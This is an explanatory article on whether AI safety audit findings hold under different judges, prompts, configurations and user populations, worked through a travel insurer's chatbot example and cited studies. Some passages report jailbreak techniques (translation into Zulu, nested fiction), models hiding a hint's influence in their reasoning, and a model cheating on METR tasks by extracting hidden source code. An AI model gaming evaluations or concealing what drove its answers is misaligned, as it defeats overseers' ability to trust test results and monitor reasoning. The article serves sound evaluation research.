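# Whether AI safety audit findings hold under other evaluators, classifiers and deployment settings

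## What an audit finding is and what it would mean for it to transfer

An AI safety audit is a structured test of an AI system against stated requirements, for example that a chatbot does not deceive its users or help them build a weapon. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe such audits as a way to identify risks by checking how well models and methods meet specific criteria. Developers audit their own models before release, and outside firms, academic groups and government institutes also run audits. Usually, the auditor puts the system through a set of test interactions, and a judge, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another language model, labels the results. The auditor then adds up the labels and publishes a rate, a ranking of several systems, or a pass.

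That published conclusion is the finding, and people rely on it well beyond the test that produced it. A hospital might buy the chatbot with the lowest rate of harmful answers, or a regulator might accept a passing result. Both assume that the conclusion would have been the same with, for example, another judge or real patients instead of test scripts. A finding transfers if the conclusion stays the same when a specified part of the test or setting changes. The change must be specified because a finding can hold under a new judge but fail with new users.

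According to *Best Practice* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that results under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. *Best Practice* is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

### From a concern to a number

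Suppose a travel insurer's chatbot answers customers' questions about their policies, and the insurer's head of compliance worries that the chatbot misleads them. An auditor agrees to find out how often it does.

She starts by defining the behaviour. "Misleads people" is too broad to count, so she settles on "false assurance": the chatbot leads a customer to believe that the policy covers something which the policy document excludes or leaves open. If she counted only flatly false statements, "you're covered for cancellation" would not count even where cover depends on a doctor's letter that the chatbot never mentioned. She could also have required an intention to mislead. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, present a Microsoft software pipeline that runs audits of this kind from a written specification, and they rejected both narrower definitions for their own audit of deception.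 Nobody can read intent off a transcript, and a rule about false statements misses omissions, invented sources and unwarranted agreement. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a definition can be precise and still fail to capture the behaviour, as it would if "unsafe" meant "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'".

To build the test cases, the auditor picks five topics (medical bills, cancellation, baggage, hire cars, existing illnesses) and four ways a customer might press for an answer, then writes five short scenario briefs for each of the 20 combinations, 100 in all. She might instead have drawn questions from the insurer's chat logs, or given half the briefs to medical bills because mistakes there cost most. Badly chosen cases can undermine every later step of the audit. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues reviewed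 a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts meant to break AI providers' usage policies. They judged that answering the ten prompts on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be fine in two. An audit using this set would mark a system down for answering those last two helpfully.

The auditor runs the conversations using a probing model, a second language model that plays the customer described in each brief for up to six turns. The auditor could also have reasonably chosen human testers, single questions without follow-up, or a more stubborn customer. A low rate of harmful transcripts with one probing model could mean that the target system behaved well or that the conversations gave it few chances to behave badly. Fogliato and colleagues make this point about simulated users in general.

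Labelling needs a judge, a rubric (the written criteria that the judge applies) and an evidence bar, which is how clear a violation must be before the judge flags it. Our auditor gives a language model ten criteria and the policy document, and tells it to flag only what the transcript plainly shows. She could instead have set the bar at any plausible sign of false assurance, or hired people as judges. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare possible judges for text that demeans social groups: sociolinguists are good at spotting linguistic patterns, members of the groups have relevant experience, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. For an insurance policy, the candidates would be claims handlers, lawyers and customers, who would probably disagree on some labels. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that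 the decision to automate grading pulls evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. The warning is about capability tests, but it seems to apply to safety audits as well.

Last, the auditor combines the judgments, counting a transcript as harmful if it violates any of the ten criteria. A laxer rule would require violations of most of the criteria that apply. Fogliato and colleagues point out that the any-violation rule compounds the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags each criterion with probability *a*, and the errors are independent, then a transcript with no violations and *k* applicable criteria is counted as harmful with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*. With ten criteria and a 2% error rate on each, that is 18%. Splitting one criterion into two finer ones would raise the figure further without any change in the chatbot. Real errors are probably not independent, so the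 formula shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

The judge flags 20 of the 100 transcripts, and the auditor publishes a harmful rate of 20%. (Some audits publish the compliant share instead, which here would be 80%.) The test cases, the probing model, the judge, the rubric and the aggregation rule together form the instrument, and the 20% depends on the instrument as much as on the chatbot. How much the instrument matters varies with the behaviour under test, but in the ASSERT deception audit, changing only the judge moved one system's compliance rate from 50% to 97%.

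### What the rate is a rate of

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) adapts a framework from political science to give evaluations of this kind a common structure. Each evaluation measures the amount of a concept in instances from a population, and all four terms must be specified. Fogliato and colleagues derive from these terms the four things a reader needs to interpret a rate: the defined concept, the unit scored, the population, and the quantity estimated.

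The concept in the insurer's case is false assurance, as the auditor defined it. Wallach and colleagues would have the auditor settle that definition before anyone builds an instrument to measure it. People who don't build AI systems, such as the compliance officer or a consumer group, could then argue about what should count as false assurance without having to interpret a judge's prompt.

Her unit is the whole conversation. The choice of unit matters because a rate published in one unit can't always be converted to another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reports that the model gave a response worse than a reference refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does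 not give the number of bad responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

The population is the easiest of the four to get wrong. The insurer wants the 20% to describe its customers' conversations, but the auditor sampled conversations produced by her briefs, her probing model and this chatbot. A quarter of her briefs may involve a customer who insists on something false, which real customers may do far less often. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical search assistant: a team that wants to know how common stereotyping is in typical use, but samples from adversarial testing, will vastly overestimate it. More test conversations would reduce the uncertainty about the audit's own population, but not the difference between that population and real customers. An audit can also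 underestimate harm. Kaur notes that a clean result on test inputs puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use without an assumption that links the two, since the harm may come from a kind of question that is rare in the test and common outside it.

In the insurer's case, the auditor estimates the average share of conversations that are harmful when each is conducted once. If she had run every brief fifty times and counted it as harmful if any run went wrong, she would have estimated a different quantity, and the number would have been much higher. In their 2026 paper on attack success rates (the share of attacks, or of attacked goals, that a judge labels successful), Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and its rival 0.31. The researchers behind the higher-scoring method had picked the most promising of 392 sampled responses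 for each goal, but scored the rival on a single response. If each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The two scores estimate different quantities, so the difference between them isn't evidence about which method works better.

### Four kinds of finding, and what would overturn each

The insurer's auditor could use the same transcripts to publish an absolute rate, a ranking, a verdict against a threshold, or a statement that the behaviour exists. Some of these findings can hold while others fail.

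The absolute rate is the easiest finding to overturn. The claim that "the chatbot gives false assurance in 20% of conversations" is wrong if a different but defensible choice puts the figure clearly outside the stated margin, and changing any of the choices described above can do that.

A ranking can survive a judge's errors if they shift every system's score by a similar amount. If a stricter judge raises the insurer's chatbot from 20% to 30% and a competitor's from 30% to 40%, the order stays the same. Uneven errors can change the order. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems that each produce harmful output half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the outputs of each. The judge labels 46% of one system's outputs harmful and 60% of the other's, because it catches more of the second system's harmful outputs and also wrongly flags more of its harmless ones. Evidence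 that a judge is equally accurate on both systems is therefore not enough to show that it ranks them correctly.

A pass or fail verdict is more robust the further the measured rate is from the limit. If the insurer tolerates 25%, the chatbot passes at 20%, and it would still pass if another judge measured 23%. The verdict also depends on the decision rule. With 100 independent conversations, the 95% interval around 20% runs from about 13% to 29%, so the chatbot would fail if the rule required the whole interval to lie under the limit. Verdicts on rare harms depend heavily on sample size. Kaur calculates that zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.57%. That supports a pass against a limit of 1% but not against 0.1%, because a system with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would produce no harmful outputs in 520 prompts about 59% of the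 time.

One case is enough to show that a behavior exists. If the auditor has a transcript in which the chatbot tells a customer that the policy covers skiing, and the policy document excludes skiing, then the chatbot is capable of false assurance, even if a hundred later conversations don't contain the error. To overturn the finding, somebody would have to show that the judge misread the transcript, the auditor used an outdated policy document, or the conversation came from another version of the chatbot. The finding therefore needs to be verified, preferably by having a person check the transcript against the policy document and by reproducing the result. In Kaur's analysis, a reproduced harmful output is evidence of capability in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure yields a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate, such an output multiplies the odds that the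 chatbot has the capability by twenty.

There is no comparable proof that the chatbot never does this. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs has too many possible inputs to cover, and that such tests have missed failures outside the typical test sets.

A sound transcript can show that a model behaves in a certain way, but not how often. Kaur, for example, reports one harmful output in 520 prompts. If the true rate were 1%, we would expect about five. Seeing only one proves that the behaviour exists, but it also favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by nearly seven to one. In adversarial testing, where testers hunt for failures, a transcript may be excellent evidence that a behaviour exists, while the measured rate may not apply to anyone's actual use.

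### Four kinds of change

It helps to distinguish four ways in which conditions can differ from those of an audit, because they call for different work. "Configuration" here means the model and its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools, filters, settings and surrounding software.

| Change | Example for the insurer | What the auditor can keep | What she needs anew |
|---|---|---|---|
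| New judge | A claims handler labels the transcripts | The transcripts | Labels |
| New elicitation | The probing model argues for ten turns | Chatbot, judge, rubric | Conversations and labels |
| New configuration | The chatbot gains a tool that searches the policy | Briefs, probing model, judge, rubric | Conversations and labels |
| New user population | Customers who write in Spanish, or after an accident | Chatbot, rubric, perhaps the judge | Test cases or real logs, then labels |

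Changing the judge takes by far the least work, since it needs no new conversations. The list loosely follows older ideas from the social sciences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts Shadish and colleagues' question of whether a cause has the same effect when the people, setting, treatment or measured outcome changes. It recommends treating a single study as informative about one specific configuration. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies a similar standard to safety experiments. Its signs of reasonable external validity include the use of several prompting strategies, test conditions that approximate realistic deployment, and results that hold across variations in setup.

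Whether a finding still holds depends on both the kind of finding and what has changed. Once the skiing transcript is verified, a new judge or a gentler probing model is unlikely to undermine it. But if the chatbot is reconfigured to look up every answer in the policy, the transcript may no longer describe the system in service, though it remains an accurate record of the old one.

### Why a number moves

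Suppose the auditor repeats the audit in spring and finds a rate of 27% instead of the earlier 20%. Fogliato and colleagues separate shifts in a reported rate into changes in the quantity being estimated, changes in the estimate when the quantity stays the same, and run-to-run variation.

Run-to-run variation, or rerun noise, is how much the result changes when the auditor repeats the identical audit. It arises because language models give different outputs to the same input. The auditor can measure it at two levels, by having the same judge label the same transcripts several times and by rerunning the conversations from the same briefs and labeling the new transcripts. Fogliato and colleagues did both. The compliance rate they measured ranged from 81% to 83% with fresh judge calls and from 82% to 87% with fresh conversations, and they treat changes smaller than the wider range as noise.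 Three reruns are few for estimating such a range, and an auditor with a tight threshold would want more.

Rerun noise doesn't include the variation that comes from which briefs the auditor happened to write. Whether the margin of error should include it depends on what she wants to know. *New Report*, released in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar point about ordinary benchmarks. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The margin of error for the wider universe is larger because it allows for the selection of questions, so the same data, correctly analysed, can show a significant difference between two models on the fixed set but not across the wider universe.

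It is less clear where a change of judge belongs. In Kaur's view, the scoring rule defines the event being counted and therefore the rate, so two judges with different standards of evidence measure different rates, and neither has to be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, assume an ideal criterion behind every judge, which can be pictured as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the written policy. On that view, both judges are estimating the same quantity and either can be mistaken. The second view is more useful to someone deciding whether to buy a chatbot, because it gives human reviewers a criterion to check against. But it requires a definition precise enough to settle borderline cases. If the definition of "false assurance" leaves open whether "you should be fine" counts, then a judge that flags the phrase and one that doesn't are in effect using different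 definitions, and Kaur's description fits better.

### Error rates, kappa and rank correlation

A few standard measures recur throughout the literature on these questions. In what follows "positive" always means labelled harmful. A false positive is a harmless transcript that the judge flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless transcripts that the judge flags, and the false negative rate is the share of all harmful ones that it misses. If the true share of harmful transcripts is *t*, then the reported harmful rate is, on average,

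(1 − false negative rate) × *t* + false positive rate × (1 − *t*).

Suppose ten of the insurer's 100 transcripts are harmful, and the judge flags nine of them and eleven of the 90 harmless ones. The false negative rate is 10% and the false positive rate is about 12%, but the reported harm rate is 20%, twice the true rate. When harm is uncommon, even a modest false positive rate can mean that most flagged transcripts are harmless.

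Often no one knows the truth, and the auditor can only compare two judges with each other. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Judge A flags 20 of the 100 transcripts, judge B flags 10, and they share 8. They also agree on the 78 that neither flags, so observed agreement is 86%. Two judges flagging at random at these rates would both flag 2% of transcripts (0.20 × 0.10) and both pass 72% (0.80 × 0.90), which gives chance agreement of 74%. Kappa divides the observed agreement above chance (0.12) by the maximum possible above chance (0.26), which gives 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Observed agreement is high mainly because most transcripts are unremarkable and both judges pass them. Of the 22 transcripts that at least one judge flagged, they agreed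 on 8. Kappa also falls when one judge flags more than the other. If all ten of B's flags had been among A's twenty, kappa would still have been only 0.62.

The usual measures of agreement between rankings are Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, which both run from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. Without ties it equals 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of systems and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each system's two ranks. Kendall's is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. If two judges rank five chatbots identically except that they swap first and second place, Spearman's correlation is 0.9 and Kendall's is 0.8, since one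 of the ten pairs has changed order. Both values would usually count as strong agreement, but an insurer that buys the top-ranked chatbot would buy a different one depending on which judge's ranking it used.

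## Scoring the same transcripts with different judges

A new judge is the cheapest of the four kinds of change to test. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used a commercial language model to relabel 10,276 transcripts for $48.99, about half a cent each. The insurer's auditor has only 100 transcripts, so she can afford several judges.

### Running the test

An evaluator comparing judges first makes sure that each one receives the same transcripts, cut in the same way if they are too long. If a test case produced several responses, she also has to decide which one counts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges on attacks meant to get past a model's safeguards. Some attacks produced several responses to each request. A keyword rule counted the attack as successful if any response passed. A trained classifier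 saw the response picked by a separate scoring model, and a prompted language model scored every response and kept the highest score. Some of the differences between the three results may therefore come from the choice of response.

Next, the auditor reruns the original judge with nothing changed to measure how much its labels vary between runs. Three runs are a reasonable minimum, since *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how consistently language models rate text, reports that using up to five made no significant difference to consistency. She should record which transcripts change label as well as the share flagged, because a judge can flag 20 transcripts every time without flagging the same 20. The most consistent judge in that study gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on one benchmark of chatbot answers.

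Much of this noise depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. But a consistent judge may still be too harsh or too lenient, and averaging many runs of the same judge makes the score steadier without removing that bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), eleven models scored essays. The choice of temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs but hardly affected how severely each judge scored.

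Then she scores the same transcripts with other judges, changing one thing at a time. She first rewords the prompt for the same model, then gives the original prompt to another company's model, and finally uses a different kind of judge, such as a keyword rule or a claims handler. If she changed the model and the prompt together, she couldn't tell which one affected the result.

For each new judge, she cross-tabulates its labels with the original ones. Judges A and B from the kappa example, who flagged 20 and 10 transcripts, give this table:

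| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 8 | 12 |
| A passes | 2 | 78 |

The judges dispute 14 transcripts. If reruns of judge A changed only three labels, rerun noise can't account for that many disputes.

Last, she reads the 14 transcripts on which the judges disagree, preferably without knowing which judge flagged which. Suppose that in most of the 12 flagged only by A, the chatbot said something like "you should be fine", and that in both flagged only by B, it cited a clause that doesn't exist. The 12 show that her definition is unclear about whether vague reassurance counts, so she and the insurer have to decide. Judge A simply missed the other two. She should also read a few transcripts on which the judges agree, since both can make the same mistake.

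Reading the responses can quickly settle a disagreement between judges. One of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates a harmful request into a language with little training text, such as Zulu. Its success rate was 96.0% under the keyword rule, which counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, 62.7% under the trained classifier and 2.7% under the prompted language model. The attack ranked first of eight under the first two judges and last under the third. When the researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the target models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm.

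### Three judges on 10,276 reasoning traces

Young's study, the largest of these comparisons, is about the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Overseers could monitor a model by reading this reasoning, but only if it reveals what influenced the answer. Young gave 12 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint might be a professor's opinion (Young calls this a sycophancy hint), the model's own supposed earlier answer (consistency), an answer key in the question's metadata, a note about what the automated grader expects, or an answer obtained through unauthorised access (unethical).

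Young kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and had three judges label whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young calls the share of cases in which it did "faithfulness", so higher rates mean better behaviour. A set of 38 keyword patterns put faithfulness at 74.4%. A pipeline that applied the same patterns, then sent the unmatched traces to a panel of three language models for a majority vote, put it at 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 alone put it at 69.7%.

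The pipeline and Sonnet differ by 12.9 percentage points, or 1,324 traces, but they disagree on far more traces than that. The pipeline alone accepted 2,046 traces and Sonnet alone accepted 722, so they gave different labels to 27% of the total. The disagreement also varies greatly with the type of hint:

| Hint | Traces | Pipeline rate | Sonnet rate | Only pipeline accepts | Only Sonnet accepts | Kappa |
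|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, prints the keyword patterns and the judge prompt, which explain most of the sycophancy gap. For example, a trace might include the professor's suggestion of answer B, followed by a claim that careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The pipeline accepts this trace because it matches a pattern for phrases like "professor suggested". Sonnet rejects it because the prompt instructs Sonnet to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, and to reject a trace that mentions a hint only to verify it independently.

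The panel had the same prompt as Sonnet, but it saw only the traces that no pattern had matched and couldn't overrule the patterns. In effect, the pipeline accepts a trace that mentions the hint or depends on it, while Sonnet requires dependence. The panel rejected the 722 traces that only Sonnet accepted, so language models disagreed about these under the same instructions. They also saw different amounts of text, because Young cut each trace to 4,000 characters for the panel and 8,000 for Sonnet. One model's median trace was 3,818 tokens, very roughly 15,000 characters.

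Young regards both standards as defensible. Mentioning the hint may be enough to alert a human overseer, since anyone who reads "the professor suggested B" can follow it up. It isn't enough for an honest account of why the model answered as it did. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful.

The figure for keyword patterns alone is less reliable than the pipeline and Sonnet figures, which are consistent throughout. Young also breaks it down by hint type, and those rates, weighted by the number of traces, average about 82% instead of 74.4%. One of the breakdowns must be wrong, so it is unclear whether the panel added eight points to the pipeline's rate or less than one.

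The choice of judge also changed the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. These two models account for 72 of the 94 points in the sum of squared rank differences, and no other model moved more than three places. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.16 to 0.90) because there are only 12 models. Sycophancy hints seem to explain much of Qwen's fall. Sonnet accepted only 24.2% of its traces with those hints, the lowest share of any model, but 96.4% of its traces with grader hints, the highest. In *Lie to Me*, Young describes the relative rankings as stable across the two judges. The bottom place is stable and the top nearly so, but the order of Qwen and OLMo reverses.

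### McNemar's test

The usual way to check whether two judges' rates differ by more than chance is McNemar's test, which uses only the disputed transcripts. Let *b* be the number that only the first judge labels positive, and *c* the number that only the second does. If the two judges have the same underlying rate, each disputed transcript is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. Then *b* has an expected value of (*b* + *c*)/2 and a variance of (*b* + *c*)/4. Squaring the distance from the expected value and dividing by the variance gives

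χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

If the rates really are equal, this exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time and 10.83 only 0.1% of the time.

For the sycophancy hints, *b* is 883 and *c* is 2, so the result is (883 − 2)²/(883 + 2), or about 877. A fair coin would essentially never produce such a split. For the insurer's judges, the disputes split 12 to 2, which gives 100/14, or 7.1. With so few disputes, an exact coin-toss calculation is safer. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 1.3% of the time, so the fall from 20% to 10% is probably not due to chance.

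A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. For the grader hints, the test statistic is 83²/543, or 12.7, which is significant at the 0.1% level, although the rates differ by only 2.9 points. The test also assumes that transcripts are independent, and Young's are not fully independent because 12 models answered the same 498 questions. No plausible correction for this would change the conclusion about the sycophancy hints, but the grader result would no longer be significant at 5% if the correction cut the effective sample to under a third.

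A small χ² also does not mean that the judges agree. If each judge flagged 300 transcripts that the other did not, χ² would be zero because their flag rates would be identical, but they would disagree on 600 transcripts.

### A different cutoff or a different concept

Two judges may score the same transcript differently because they require different amounts of evidence for the same behavior, or because they define the behavior differently. The auditor can fix the first problem by restating in the prompt how much evidence is required, but for the second she has to revisit the definition.

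The table of disputes can help show whether two judges score transcripts differently or only use different cutoffs. Suppose each judge scores every transcript for false assurance and flags those above its cutoff. If only the cutoffs differ, the judge with the lower one flags everything the other does, so all the disputes go one way. If disputes go both ways, and there are more than rerun noise would produce, the scores themselves differ.

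The prompts show that the judges applied different concepts to the sycophancy hints, although this test suggests a shifted cutoff there and a difference of concept only on the metadata hints. Reasoning that relies on a professor's opinion nearly always mentions the professor, so traces that show dependence are almost a subset of those that show mention. The test can't separate the two explanations in this case, because a narrower concept inside a broader one produces the same one-way pattern as a stricter cutoff.

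A lopsided split in disagreements can also result from different acceptance rates alone. The pipeline rejected only 56 of the 2,034 sycophancy traces, so Sonnet alone could have accepted at most 56. With these acceptance rates and unrelated labels, the pipeline alone would have accepted about 911 traces and Sonnet alone about 30. The actual counts were 883 and 2. The first is close to what unrelated labels would give, so only the second shows that the judges' labels are related. With rates this far apart, kappa could not have exceeded 0.064 even if the pipeline had accepted every trace that Sonnet accepted, so the value of 0.06 mainly reflects the gap in rates.

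Comparing the judges on different groups of transcripts is more informative. If they differ only in their cutoff, the stricter one can't have the higher rate in any group. Sonnet's rate is 43.4 points below the pipeline's on sycophancy hints but 9.5 points above it on metadata hints, so the judges must differ in more than their cutoff. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal. Their trained classifier counted 94 of 150 translation attacks as successful, while the prompted model counted 4. For an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, the classifier counted none and the prompted model counted 56.

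The auditor can also ask each judge for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. *SpatialChain* (2026), a benchmark of how models reason about images, compares raters on continuous scores because yes/no labels mix disagreement about the case with disagreement about the cutoff. If the insurer's two judges put the transcripts in nearly the same order, she can lower judge B's cutoff until it also flags 20 and count the disputes again. If few remain, the judges differed mainly in their cutoffs. This wouldn't work for a keyword rule that only gives a yes or no.

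When a concept has two parts, it is better to ask judges about each separately. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), a study of attempts to steer AI agents' decisions, has judges label first whether an agent's reasoning mentions a concept and then whether the agent uses it as a justification. Claude Opus 5 gave the same answer on a second pass 99.9% of the time for mention and 99.0% for justification. Separating the questions confined the disagreement between judges to the harder one, justification. When three different judges labelled the traces that all of them agreed contained a mention, they were unanimous about justification in 83.9% of cases.

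### Rewording the judge's prompt

A judge's cutoff can shift even when the judge model and the definition of harm stay the same. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard test of whether models assist with harmful behaviour, with one response per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the responses under 12 different prompts, making 28,812 judgments. All the prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Zhang told the judge to assess each response claim by claim in six prompts and to give one overall assessment in the other six. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona, and Zhang worded each of the four resulting combinations in three ways.

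The harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Most of this difference came from supposedly equivalent wordings, which moved the rate by up to 20.1 points within a single combination. The rate was 21.1% with the system prompt "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% with "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level", which appears to mean the same thing. If a buyer's limit were 25%, DeepSeek V3 would pass under six of the 12 prompts and fail under the other six.

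The ranking of the models changed much less. The average Kendall correlation between rankings from different prompts was 0.89, so two prompts on average ordered slightly less than one of the 15 pairs of models differently. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest rate or tied for the lowest. Wordings that made the judge stricter raised the rates of most models together, much as a lower cutoff would. The ranking was least stable in the middle, where the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the prompt in 83.6% of the samples when Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests.

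Much of the movement came from the 100 requests involving copyright. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across prompts, while no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from about 6% to 18%, and copyright could account for roughly ten of those 12 points. Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether, for instance, a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. An auditor interested in weapons or cybercrime should therefore expect shifts much smaller than the headline figure, at least with this judge.

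Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording was most accurate. The study's check on the 4.6% of judge outputs that software couldn't parse lists a range of 6.4 points for GLM-5, but the main results give 18.6. The check may therefore come from other data, and it offers little reassurance about the main results. In a supplementary experiment with three judge models, the average correlation between rankings fell to 0.74. But GLM-5, the harshest judge, also received all the prompts with the third wording, which had been the harshest with Sonnet as judge, so the effects of model and wording can't be separated.

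Other studies also found that comparisons held when the judge changed. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, rescored all its stored responses with a second model, and its conclusions about which attack conditions were more successful did not change. Further judges, used on part of the data, gave different absolute rates because they disagreed on whether the runnable skeleton of an attack counts as harmful when the harmful content is missing.

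Sometimes even the rates barely change with a different judge. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models for robots and other physical agents understand and respond to risks, rescored five systems using two models from other companies as judges in place of GPT-5. No score changed by more than 1.5 points, and only three systems changed rank, all of which had been within 1.9 points of one another. The judges worked from fixed reference answers and criteria for each field of the response, which probably left them less to interpret than a general question about harm would.

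### One set of runs, three time horizons

Auditors sometimes agree on what happened in a transcript but not on how to score it. In June 2026, the independent AI evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

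METR's standard rule, which counts runs with cheating as failures, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Scoring a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, though nobody knows whether that is true. Scoring it as a success treats finding the answer as doing the work. Discarding disputed runs is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model at this level. The insurer's auditor would have a similar problem if she dropped the 14 transcripts her judges disagreed on, because those are probably the borderline cases.

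The model's rank also depends on the scoring rule. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the standard rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A result of over 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

METR published all three figures but considers none of them a robust measurement. It still judged that the model does not reach the level of self-improvement capability that OpenAI's framework classes as critical. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

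## Checking judges against human labels and correcting the result

Scoring the same transcripts with several judges shows how much a finding depends on the judge, but not which judge is right. Even if five judges put the insurer's harmful rate at 20%, they could all be making the same mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four safety classifiers with human labels and found that the classifiers' errors overlap heavily. One classifier judged 54% of all responses correctly, but only 17% of those that the other three got wrong. If the errors were unrelated, its accuracy would be about the same on both. For several of the harmful requests, the classifiers agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the human labels, since every accurate judge would appear to be wrong about a mislabelled response.

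### Building the human-labelled sample

The insurer's auditor has only 100 transcripts, so claims handlers could label all of them. If the insurer asked her to compare three chatbots, with 1,000 transcripts each, she would have to draw a sample for the handlers to label. The sample should come from these transcripts rather than from a public set of labelled responses, because a judge's error rates depend on what it is judging.

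She divides the transcripts by chatbot and by how the simulated customer presses for an answer, then draws some from every group. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a study of how models refuse harmful requests, similarly spread 300 human-labelled responses across the conditions behind its main claims. The judge did well overall, but in one control condition where it had reported a 32.3% success rate, the human raters found far fewer successes. A sample not spread across conditions could easily have missed this.

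The sample must also include transcripts that the judge passed, so that the auditor can estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed. Suppose the judge flags 200 of one chatbot's transcripts and passes 800. People read 50 from each group and label 25 of the flagged ones and 2 of the others harmful because they give false assurance. The auditor sampled one in four flagged transcripts and one in 16 passed ones, so the estimated totals are 100 harmful transcripts flagged and 32 passed. By this estimate, the judge catches 76% of harmful transcripts. Using the sample counts without scaling them would give 25 of 27, or 93%, because flagged transcripts are overrepresented in the sample. The scaled totals also put the chatbot's harmful rate at 13.2%, compared with the judge's 20%.

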